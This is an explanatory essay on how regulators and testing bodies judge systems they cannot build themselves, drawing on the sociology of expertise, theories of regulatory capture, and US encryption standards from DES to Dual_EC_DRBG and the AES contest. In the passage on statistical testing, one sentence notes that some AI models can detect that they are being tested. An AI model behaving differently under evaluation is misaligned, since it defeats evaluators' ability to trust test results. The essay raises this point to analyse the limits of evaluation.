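# Can regulators credibly evaluate systems they lack the expertise to build?

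## What it takes to judge a system one cannot build

Companies that make a technology usually understand it better than the officials who regulate it. The gap is widest where only a few private firms can make the product. Governments have faced this problem with encryption, commercial satellite images, the models that banks use to estimate their own risks, and more recently frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In such cases a regulator, in the broad sense that includes testing institutes with no power to forbid anything, must judge a system that its own staff could not have built.

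A similar problem arose in physics in 1992, when the American physicist Joseph Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress about gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that moving masses give off. Weber had spent decades trying to detect them with large metal bars, and he had a new theory of how sensitive the bars were. He told Congress that the much more expensive detectors his rivals favoured, laser interferometers, were a waste of money. Physicists in the field easily dismissed this claim, but Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, asks how an outside decision-maker was to judge it. Interferometers settled the matter in 2015 by making the first accepted detection, but in 1992 a member of Congress had to weigh Weber's equations against those of physicists who wanted the money for their own machine.

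An evaluation of a system is credible if it is likely to be right and outsiders have good reason to believe it. The evaluator needs competence, so that the verdict is probably right, and independence, so that there is no reason to distort it. The interferometer physicists had the competence but also a large stake in the answer, while Congress had no stake in either detector but could not follow the argument. Most of the arrangements that governments have tried since, in fields far from physics, are attempts to combine enough competence and independence in one body.

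### Builder's expertise and evaluator's expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the skill needed to do the work of a field, such as running experiments, writing code or building detectors. For a regulated product, this is builder's expertise. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about the work as its practitioners do, without being able to do it. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares it to fluency in a language, and people acquire it in much the same way, through years of conversation with people who already have it. Interactional expertise forms a large part of evaluator's expertise, the skill needed to question builders and judge their work.

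Collins, a sociologist, had followed gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he attended nearly every conference they held. He could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus, yet he thought he could make reasonable technical judgments, and he remarked that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in a similar position. To test this, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist from the field answered. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, with the names removed, and tried to say which were his. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

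In 2015, when he had been going to about one meeting a year, Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more participants. Markers scored each answer from 1 (does not know the physics) to 4 (knows it), for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 physicists from other specialties | Marked by 2 social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 19 |
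| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 20 |

The left-hand column supports his theory. The scores of the astronomers and astrophysicists are perhaps more useful to a government. These scientists worked in the same department as the specialists but scored barely better than the social scientists. Their general scientific training did not give them expertise in a neighboring specialty, which is a problem for a ministry that hopes to cover every technology with one pool of technical staff. In the other two columns, markers from outside the field could hardly tell the groups apart, so the public will have trouble telling from a regulator's reports whether its staff understand the subject.

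This evidence is weak because it comes from one subject, who also helped develop the theory, and only a handful of judges. Sounding right to physicists is also easier than catching their mistakes, and a regulator's job is to catch mistakes.

Collins once gave a wrong answer to a question about which kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground. He believed that he was right and the physicists were wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that his answer, about wind changing the density of the air above the detector, had been correct ten years earlier. The field had since decided that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered far more, and he had missed the change. An evaluator's expertise becomes outdated without regular contact with builders. Where all the builders work for a few firms, staying competent means spending a lot of time with the people one is supposed to judge.

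Evaluators also learn whom to take seriously through contact with the field. In 1996 Weber published a paper reporting a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else in the field had read it, because Weber's standing had fallen so low. To an outsider it looked like potentially Nobel-winning work, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server. Collins found this sense of who is credible the hardest part of his expertise to keep up. He could fill a technical gap with a short conversation, but learning the competence and biases of a whole community takes years.

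### A novice between two experts

A regulator without an evaluator's expertise is in the position of a juror. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, has no useful opinion on the subject, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still justify trusting one expert over the other. Regulators can get some of these much more easily than others.

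Goldman lists the experts' own arguments first. A novice usually cannot tell whether the premises are true, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman treats this as a weak sign, since a good debater can fake it. A regulator has a more basic difficulty, because there may be no informed opponent to argue the other side when one firm has built the system and nobody else has seen inside it.

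Novices can easily give too much weight to agreement among experts. When expert X endorses a claim, how much more confident a novice should become depends on the chance that X would endorse it if it were true, divided by the chance that X would endorse it if it were false. If expert Y then agrees, the novice should multiply that ratio by a second one: the chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true, divided by the chance that Y agrees with X if it is false. If Y would agree with X 80% of the time either way, the second ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of ten more experts like Y. Y's agreement is useful to the extent that Y would have noticed an error that X missed. Experts who all trained at the same few firms, or who all rely on the developer's own test results, may well miss the same errors.

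Credentials and ratings, Goldman's next category, are the easiest evidence for a regulator to obtain, since it can ask for a degree certificate. But a credential means that earlier experts were satisfied with the holder, so it is an indirect form of expert agreement and has the same weakness.

Regulators can also consider an expert's interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Regulators are fairly well placed here, because the law can oblige people to disclose who pays them. But a firm presenting its own product always has an interest, so a regulator learns little from the disclosure. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when every available expert may be biased or have aims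 of their own. He suspects that this is the usual situation, and it surely is for a regulator facing a new industry.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Novices can therefore verify an expert's skill without acquiring it. A regulator can do the same when outcomes are frequent, prompt and easy to observe, as they are for a bank's forecasts of its daily losses. This method does not work for a developer's assurance that its system will not cause a rare disaster, because the track record would come too late to be useful.

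*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that a novice has little hope of settling the disputed issue directly, but doubts that judging the experts' reliability instead will dependably lead to a better-justified belief. That may be right about jurors, but Goldman's puzzle assumes that the novice must remain a novice. Whether a government remains one depends largely on its budget. It can hire people who know the field, or pay for the kind of years-long contact with specialists that made a sociologist a passable judge of gravitational-wave physics.

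### When checking is easier than making

Some claims also need much less expertise to check than others. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a standard example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if somebody hands over a list of 300 names, a clerk can check it by looking up whether each of the 44,850 pairs are friends.

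If no such group exists, there is no list to hand over, and nobody knows a short way to confirm this in general. Checking a "no" may therefore be infeasible, even though checking a "yes" is easy.

Machine-checked proof is the extreme case of easy checking. In 1999, two computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps, where n is the number of variables in the formula. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it by publishing a method, found by its AI, whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language in which the author spells out each step so fully that a small program can confirm that it follows from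 the steps before. The person running the program doesn't need to understand the argument or trust its author. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself, but that the hypothesis could safely be taken as refuted.

In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admitted that he had given up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field. "Sometimes you have to trust the authors", he wrote, along with others who have hopefully read the paper. If a leading specialist takes theorems on trust, a regulator need not be embarrassed to take some things on trust too, but it should know what it is taking on trust and from whom.

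Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it means what everyone thinks it means. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found the statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper. He also worked out that the new method is no different from brute force on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the theorem is true, but the method is no help to anyone with a formula to solve. Similarly, a regulator who receives a proof that a piece of software meets its specification still has to judge whether the specification covers the dangers that matter, even if the proof is perfect. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts a form of raw research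 data, and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

The claim that a system has no serious flaw is at the other extreme. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was such a claim, because it denied that any fast enough method existed. Able people studied it for 27 years before a single construction refuted it. Failed attempts to find a flaw are evidence that there is none, but no finite number of them proves it.

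Even if a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, because a system that bad would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a clean run. Lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. The figure also holds only if the trials resemble actual use. They may not, because attackers pick the worst inputs and some AI models can detect that they are being tested.

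So a regulator's report of a flaw is much easier to verify than an all-clear. The regulator can demonstrate a flaw for anyone to see, but it has no comparable way to show that a system has none. To accept an all-clear, outsiders have to believe that the evaluator knew where to look, looked hard, and would have reported any flaws it found.

### Capture

Researchers who study capture examine whether a regulator would speak up. The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) quotes Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who define capture as a state in which regulation "consistently or repeatedly" favors the regulated industry over the public. Their full definition adds that the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Researchers have described three main routes to capture.

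Material interest is the oldest explanation for regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry will generally acquire the regulation it wants. Its members each have a lot to gain, so they organise and offer politicians votes and money, while the public's losses are spread so thinly that people have little reason to fight. An individual official may be swayed by the prospect of a job at the firm, a possibility that researchers have tested with data on careers.

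A regulator can also depend on the firm for its knowledge. In a model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a legislature pays a firm for a service without knowing whether the firm's costs are high or low, so a low-cost firm can profit by passing for a high-cost one. The legislature therefore employs an agency, which sometimes discovers the truth and sometimes learns nothing. An agency that discovers low costs can report them, or it can accept favours from the firm and claim to have learned nothing. The firm will offer favours worth up to the profit it would lose if the agency reported the truth. To prevent such a deal, the legislature must make reporting low costs worth at least as much to the agency, or write contracts that leave the firm less profit to hide. The problem arises because the legislature cannot tell whether an agency that reports finding nothing is honest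 or bought, and a regulator's all-clear presents the same difficulty.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a form of dependence that involves no favours. Firms can overwhelm an agency with technical submissions that the law obliges it to consider, until hardly anyone outside the industry has the resources to follow the proceedings.

The remaining route is a shared outlook, which *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) calls cultural capture. ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, quotes Kwak, a legal scholar, as saying that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, regard as higher in status, or know socially. This route requires no dishonesty, and it is the awkward one for Collins's account of expertise, because the years of coffee, lunch and dinner that made him competent also,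 as he says, made him like the physicists and want their project to succeed.

People allege regulatory capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, criticise the use of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it is evidence only that one interested lawyer expected them to. Carpenter and Moss also criticise an argument about factory rules on cotton dust. An economist had noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they valued the rules as a barrier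 to newcomers. The rules might equally have lasted because American law is hard to change, or because the public supported them.

Moss and Carpenter require anyone alleging capture to show three things: what the public interest required, in enough detail that someone could dispute it; that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted; and that the industry intended the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Cultural capture will rarely pass this test because regulatory decisions have too many causes at once. Kwak (2016) acknowledges this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*: "I completely concede the identification problem." Moss and Carpenter also distinguish degrees of capture. Weak capture makes regulation less useful to the public but still better than none, while strong capture makes it harmful on balance. They suspect that strong capture is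 far less common.

The standard matters for regulators who lack the expertise to build the systems they evaluate, because ignorance and capture can produce the same lenient verdict. An agency that failed to report a flaw may not have understood the technology well enough to see it, or may have been too close to the firm to mention it. The remedies conflict, since capture calls for more distance from the firm and ignorance calls for more contact.

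### Four questions for each case

The cases differ a good deal in technology and law, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. What did the regulator check directly? This covers whatever its own staff tested, measured or recomputed, and whether the claim was of a kind that checking could settle.
2. What did it take on trust? Some trust is unavoidable, so the thing to find out is whose word the regulator accepted, and whether that person or firm gained from the answer.
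3. Who found the errors? If outsiders, rivals or events in the world kept finding what the regulator had missed, that is a track record, and a poor one.
4. Who could check the checker? Somebody without a stake in the verdict needs enough access and enough evaluator's expertise to repeat the work, or at least to notice that it was never done.

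## Encryption standards: when the civilian agency relied on the NSA

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and a key is the secret number that controls the scrambling. Anyone with the key can unscramble the message. Designers normally assume that an attacker knows the cipher, so the protection has to come from the key. They measure its length in binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A designer can also build in a backdoor, which lets someone other than the sender and the recipient read the messages. A backdoor may be hidden or openly announced.

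In the United States, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, chose ciphers for civilian government use. Banks and software companies generally followed its choices. In the 1970s, however, NBS had little cryptographic expertise of its own, and far less than the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects the government's communications and intercepts other people's, so it was competent to judge a cipher but also had a standing reason to prefer one it could break.

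Private firms usually have the expertise to build the systems that regulators evaluate, but most of the expertise in encryption was inside a secretive part of the government. Firms and universities caught up over the next few decades and found most of the errors.

### DES: a short key and eight unexplained tables

In 1973 the NBS asked for proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM eventually submitted one, and the NBS asked the NSA to assess it. The cipher became a federal standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), but outsiders distrusted two of its features.

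The first was the length of the key. An earlier IBM cipher had used 128 bits, but DES used 56. According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency had wanted 48 bits and IBM 64, and they compromised. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford calculated that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, which was too much for most criminals but affordable for an intelligence agency. The NBS disputed the estimate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

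The second feature was a set of eight tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. They are the part of DES that stops an attacker from writing the cipher as a set of simple equations and solving for the key. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the entries, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Only a summary of the report was public, so anyone who doubted the NSA had to trust the committee.

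The explanation emerged around 1990, when the Israeli academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If certain differences between the encrypted versions appear more often than chance would predict, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. The method worked well on several other ciphers, but against DES it needed about 140 trillion chosen messages because the S-boxes made the useful differences rare. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that this was deliberate. His team had known of the attack in 1974 and, after talking to the NSA, kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack.

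The critics were right about the key and wrong about the S-boxes. They could check the key with arithmetic and a guess at the price of chips, but they couldn't check the S-boxes because the attack that explained their design was secret. The NBS was in much the same position, but it had to decide whether to approve the standard.

### Clipper: a sound cipher in a leaky system

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES, and the government feared that it would defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, which AT&T agreed to use after the government promised to buy a large number of the phones. The White House announced this alternative, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. It used a new NSA cipher, Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. It also had an openly announced backdoor called key escrow,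 in which two government agencies would each hold part of each chip's unique key and combine the parts for investigators with legal authority.

The Skipjack cipher was secret. If the NSA had published it, anyone could have built compatible devices without the backdoor. The government therefore offered to let respected outsiders examine the cipher and report publicly. NIST invited eleven experts, on condition that they obtain a security clearance and keep the cipher's workings secret. Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* that six declined.

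The five reviewers who accepted met for the first time in June 1993 and published their findings on 28 July. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack, either by trying every key or by a shortcut. The conclusion about trying every key was easy to check. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

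The claim about shortcuts depended much more on trust. The NSA said that dozens of its own analysts had attacked Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The outsiders had about five weeks and wrote that an evaluation on that scale was not feasible. They "concentrated on reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process" and ran some tests of their own on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA staff. They were certainly competent, and one of them, Walter Tuchman, had led the IBM team that designed DES. Their independence was less clear, since David Maher was then at AT&T, developing the use of the chip in its telephone.

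The reviewers' verdict has held up fairly well. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and within months Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 steps. The attack was barely faster than trying every key, and it did not extend to the full cipher. The safety margin was thin, but the reviewers were right that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy.

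The reviewers' report covered only the cipher and left the rest of the system, including the part where the trouble was, to a later report. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing product, complained at the time that there were "a million other places" to tamper with the system. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his criticism of the report's scope was fair.

Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs. After he and a colleague wrote a factual summary of an NSA briefing, the agency invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample cards containing a sister chip with the same escrow feature, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. Blaze asked how the chips stopped people from using Skipjack without including the data that the police needed.

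That data was a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). It contained three items:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the key for that conversation, which the chip had encrypted with its own key (80 bits)
- a checksum, meaning a short number for detecting alterations (16 bits)

The sending chip encrypted the whole block with another key common to all the chips. The receiving chip would not decrypt a message until it had a valid LEAF. But it lacked the sending chip's own key, so it could test only the checksum and could not verify that the serial number or the encrypted key was genuine.

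A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit block has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could have a chip test random blocks until it accepted one, then send that block in place of the real LEAF. The recipient's chip would accept it too, and the two parties could communicate under full-strength Skipjack. Anyone who opened the block for a wiretap would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key.

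With the card Blaze had, the search took an average of 28 minutes, or about 39 tries a second. At that speed, a 32-bit checksum would have made it take three and a half years, but the designers had no room for one that long. According to a NIST fact sheet that Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, manufacturers at first opposed any checksum because it could make the chips hard to use on noisy lines, then accepted one on condition that the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The designers had also lengthened the serial number from 25 bits to 32 to allow for several manufacturers. If they had given those seven bits to the checksum instead, the search would have taken about two and a half days.

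The government replied on 2 June 1994, after the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the attack did not expose anyone's messages, that 28 minutes was too long to wait before a telephone call, and that criminals had simpler options, such as buying a device without escrow. These points were all true, and Blaze had made the first two himself. But the cards he tested were for email and stored data, where a delay matters less, and NIST said that the NSA had already added safeguards to the production version.

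NIST also stated that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could disable the escrow. The length of the checksum was public, but the government had not pointed out its implications. The five reviewers had been briefed on the LEAF, but their published report did not assess it.

Blaze doubts that a longer checksum would have saved Clipper. Software encryption was becoming almost free while Clipper needed a special chip, and few people wanted the government to hold their keys. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it.

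### Dual_EC_DRBG: the two constants

Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys. If an eavesdropper can predict those numbers, even a strong cipher offers no protection. In the early 2000s NIST and the NSA worked together on a standard for generating random numbers, first through X9, a standards body for the banking industry, and then through NIST itself. NIST published the standard in 2006 with four methods, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had supplied.

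The method uses an elliptic curve, which is a kind of equation whose solutions, called points, can be added to one another. Multiplying a point by a whole number is quick, but with large numbers nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and the standard gives two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. Each round has two steps:

1. Multiply *Q* by *s*, convert the result to an ordinary number, cut off a few bits and output the rest.
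2. Multiply *P* by *s*, convert the result to a number and use it as the new *s*.

Suppose whoever supplied the points chose *Q* and a secret number *a*, and set *P* = *aQ*. An eavesdropper who knows *a* can take one output, guess the missing bits to recover *sQ*, and multiply it by *a*. Since *a* × *sQ* = *s* × *aQ* = *sP*, this gives the generator's new secret number, which the eavesdropper can use to compute every later output. With the smallest of the standard's curves, the generator cut off 16 bits, so there were 65,536 possibilities to try, the same number as in the attack on Clipper. People who don't know *a* can't carry out the attack, or tell from *P* and *Q* whether someone else can.

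The NSA supplied the points *P* and *Q* used in Dual EC DRBG. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, explains in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that someone raised the danger of this in an X9 meeting while the standard was still being prepared. The obvious remedy was to replace the points with ones generated by a procedure anyone could repeat, which would show that nobody had chosen them to fit a secret number. But the threat did not seem real to the committee, and at least one company had already built a product with the original points. The committee kept them and let users generate their own, though as far as NIST knows, nobody did.

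A second flaw was that the output was slightly biased, so it did not look perfectly random. Kristian Gjøsteen, and independently Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, demonstrated this in papers in early 2006. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein complained on the cr.yp.to blog (2014) that NIST had gone ahead although the method plainly failed the accepted definition of security. Cutting off half of each output would have largely fixed both flaws, making the bias negligible and leaving an eavesdropper who knew *a* with some 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try.

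In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible backdoor at a major cryptography conference, but NIST did not advise people against the method for another six years. In September 2013 news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strongly suggested that the NSA had planted the backdoor. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the method and published a revised standard without it in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Nobody has published the number *a*. Many cryptographers believe the NSA probably has it, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*.

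NIST has been candid about its part in this. Kelsey, in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, says the method should never have entered the standard in that form, and that NIST "relied on NSA for expertise we lacked" on elliptic curves. He also says that the editing committee ignored or played down outside comments, that one of its members championed the method, and that the records were poor. The standard did not list its NSA co-authors.

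A lack of expertise explains only part of the failure. NIST may not have been able to find the flaws itself, but other people found them and told NIST about them, and they supplied the mathematics behind the bias. An agency that cannot build a system, or even analyse it well, can still ask why a supplier with an interest in the result should pick the constants.

### What the advisory committee could examine

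NIST asked its main outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. The board recruited seven experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. They had from April to June 2014 to do the work, and each wrote a separate report because federal law on advisory committees did not allow a joint one. The board's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) drew on all seven reports. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, involve outside researchers more, use open competitions where appropriate, and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) summarised the reviewers' diagnosis as too little expertise within NIST and too much trust in the NSA.

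The experts' remit covered NIST's procedures but not the NSA's, so they could not establish whether the NSA had acted deliberately. NIST told them that it had done a technical review but no formal internal investigation. The Visiting Committee believed that NIST had reconstructed events in good faith and as thoroughly as it could, "given the records and time available". Kelsey admits that old drafts and minutes were often hard to find.

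NIST could not stop consulting the NSA. As it noted when it released the report, a 2002 law directs it to consult other agencies, including the NSA. In its formal response, NIST put another $6 million into cryptography and related security work, began to revise its agreement with the NSA, and promised to publish comments on its drafts, including the NSA's. Kelsey thought such changes "might help, but mostly they're not enough", and that more independent expertise and a different culture at NIST would matter more.

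The affair damaged NIST's position less than one might expect. The American agency kept supplying standards to countries that do not necessarily trust it, and Kostyuk and Landau (2022) find in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that no credible rival has replaced it. This is weak evidence that people believed NIST's verdicts, since they may have had no alternative.

### The curve seeds: a sound standard with a missing explanation

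After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, people re-examined the NSA's other contributions. The most important was a family of elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000 for digital signatures, which show that a message or website is genuine. Much of the web depends on these curves.

Each curve came with a seed, an arbitrary 160-bit number. Feeding the seed through a scrambling function called SHA-1 produces one of the numbers that define the curve. Anyone can repeat this step to confirm that the NSA did not choose a curve first and then make up a seed to fit it. But the NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and it could have tried one after another until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

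Most specialists were not very worried. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that a weakness known to the NSA in 1997 was unlikely to have escaped everyone else for so long. But in the 2014 review, Rivest recommended changing the signature standard because of the unexplained curves, according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*. NIST acknowledged "legitimate questions" about the curves' origin and said it knew of no attack. It began re-evaluating the curves, although no one had shown a flaw in them.

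The NSA could not show how the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves were made because it no longer had the original phrase behind them. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had reportedly produced the seeds, remembered scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the phrase. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) included a prediction that finding it would be a devastating blow to the theory that the seeds had a malicious origin.

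Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced in October that its AI model had traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone at the NSA had started from the computer's clock, and not to a phrase. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) obtained the same seeds with a separate program he wrote. The most widely used curve, P-256, comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and its seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried. Readers can repeat the calculation themselves to check the result without trusting Anthropic or the NSA.

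The procedure yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda calculated how much room for cheating this leaves. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the NSA had been free to choose any of them as the starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to steer the choice towards a rare class of weak curves, but it needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options. The discovery rules that method out. It does not strictly exclude a secret weakness that affects one curve in a billion, but public research would also have had to miss that weakness for more than 25 years.

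One line of documentation in 1997 would have prevented most of this. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, Bernstein's popular alternative, although quantum-resistant methods are due to replace both.

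## Encryption products: open competitions and paid laboratories

By the late 1990s DES was ageing and few people wanted Clipper, so NIST needed a new cipher but had little prospect of designing one itself. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, recalls that the institute had only a small group of cryptographers, and that designing and evaluating ciphers did not count as a significant part of its work. Smid, who led the project, also had no money for outside research. After checking that the NSA did not object, his team decided to hold a contest in which cryptographers around the world would do most of the evaluation for free.

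A contest like this tests a design, but it doesn't show whether a particular chip or program implements that design safely. Governments mostly rely on accredited laboratories to check this. These are private testing firms that the government approves and the product's maker usually pays. Neither arrangement requires the agency to match the builders' skill, but the contests have the better record.

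### AES: rivals as evaluators

The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) took almost five years. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2000), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, describe the main steps up to the choice of a winner:

1. In 1997 NIST announced the project, held a public workshop on the criteria, and called for entries. Entrants had to publish their designs and let anyone in the world use the winner without paying royalties.
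2. In August 1998 NIST presented 15 candidates from twelve countries and asked everyone to look for weaknesses.
3. A year later, after a conference on the results, it cut the field to five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.
4. The second round lasted about nine months. Researchers submitted 37 papers to its conference, and NIST received 136 sets of public comments.
5. In October 2000 NIST proposed Rijndael, which became the standard in November 2001.

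The entrants were well placed to judge one another. Biham, who had helped discover differential cryptanalysis, was on the Serpent team. The Twofish team included Kelsey, who later worked at NIST, and Niels Ferguson, who later helped expose the possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2000 Kelsey, Ferguson and several colleagues published the first attacks on versions of Rijndael cut to seven and eight rounds. A round is one pass of the scrambling procedure, and the full cipher has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length.

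Since anyone could check a published attack, NIST could use the work of people who badly wanted their competitors to lose.

NIST itself tested how fast the candidates ran, how much memory they used, and whether their output looked random. It "relied on the public security analysis conducted by the cryptographic community" to judge their security. Nobody had reported an attack on any complete finalist, so the selection team looked at how many rounds attacks on reduced versions had reached and treated the remaining rounds as a rough safety margin.

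The team still had to make decisions that the public record could not settle. *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (Jackson, 2001) lists ten members. The team considered giving each cipher a numerical score but concluded that people would only argue about the weights. It also refused some commenters' requests to add rounds to Rijndael, partly because nobody agreed on how many to add, and partly because changing the cipher would have made much of the testing out of date. These decisions took expertise in evaluating ciphers, though much less than designing one would have.

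Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed Rijndael, which beat entries from IBM and RSA Laboratories. An American agency had passed over American firms, which probably helped foreigners trust the result, and they could also read the arguments for themselves. In 2011 researchers found a way to recover a 128-bit AES key about four times faster than by trying every key, but the attack is still far too slow to be practical.

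### The post-quantum contest

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that protect most internet traffic. In December 2016 NIST asked for replacements that would resist such an attack, both for signatures and for key establishment, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. Teams submitted 82 entries, of which 69 met the requirements. NIST later opened another contest for signatures alone because most of the surviving signature methods relied on similar mathematics.

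| Contest | Entries accepted | Left after later cuts | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (1997–2001) | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Post-quantum (from 2016) | 69 | 26, then 15 | 4 in 2022 and 1 in 2025 |
| Additional signatures (from 2022) | 40 | 14, then 9 | None yet |

The third round of the post-quantum contest had seven finalists and eight reserves. In July 2022, NIST chose four winners and kept four other candidates for a fourth round. From that round it selected only HQC, a method for key establishment.

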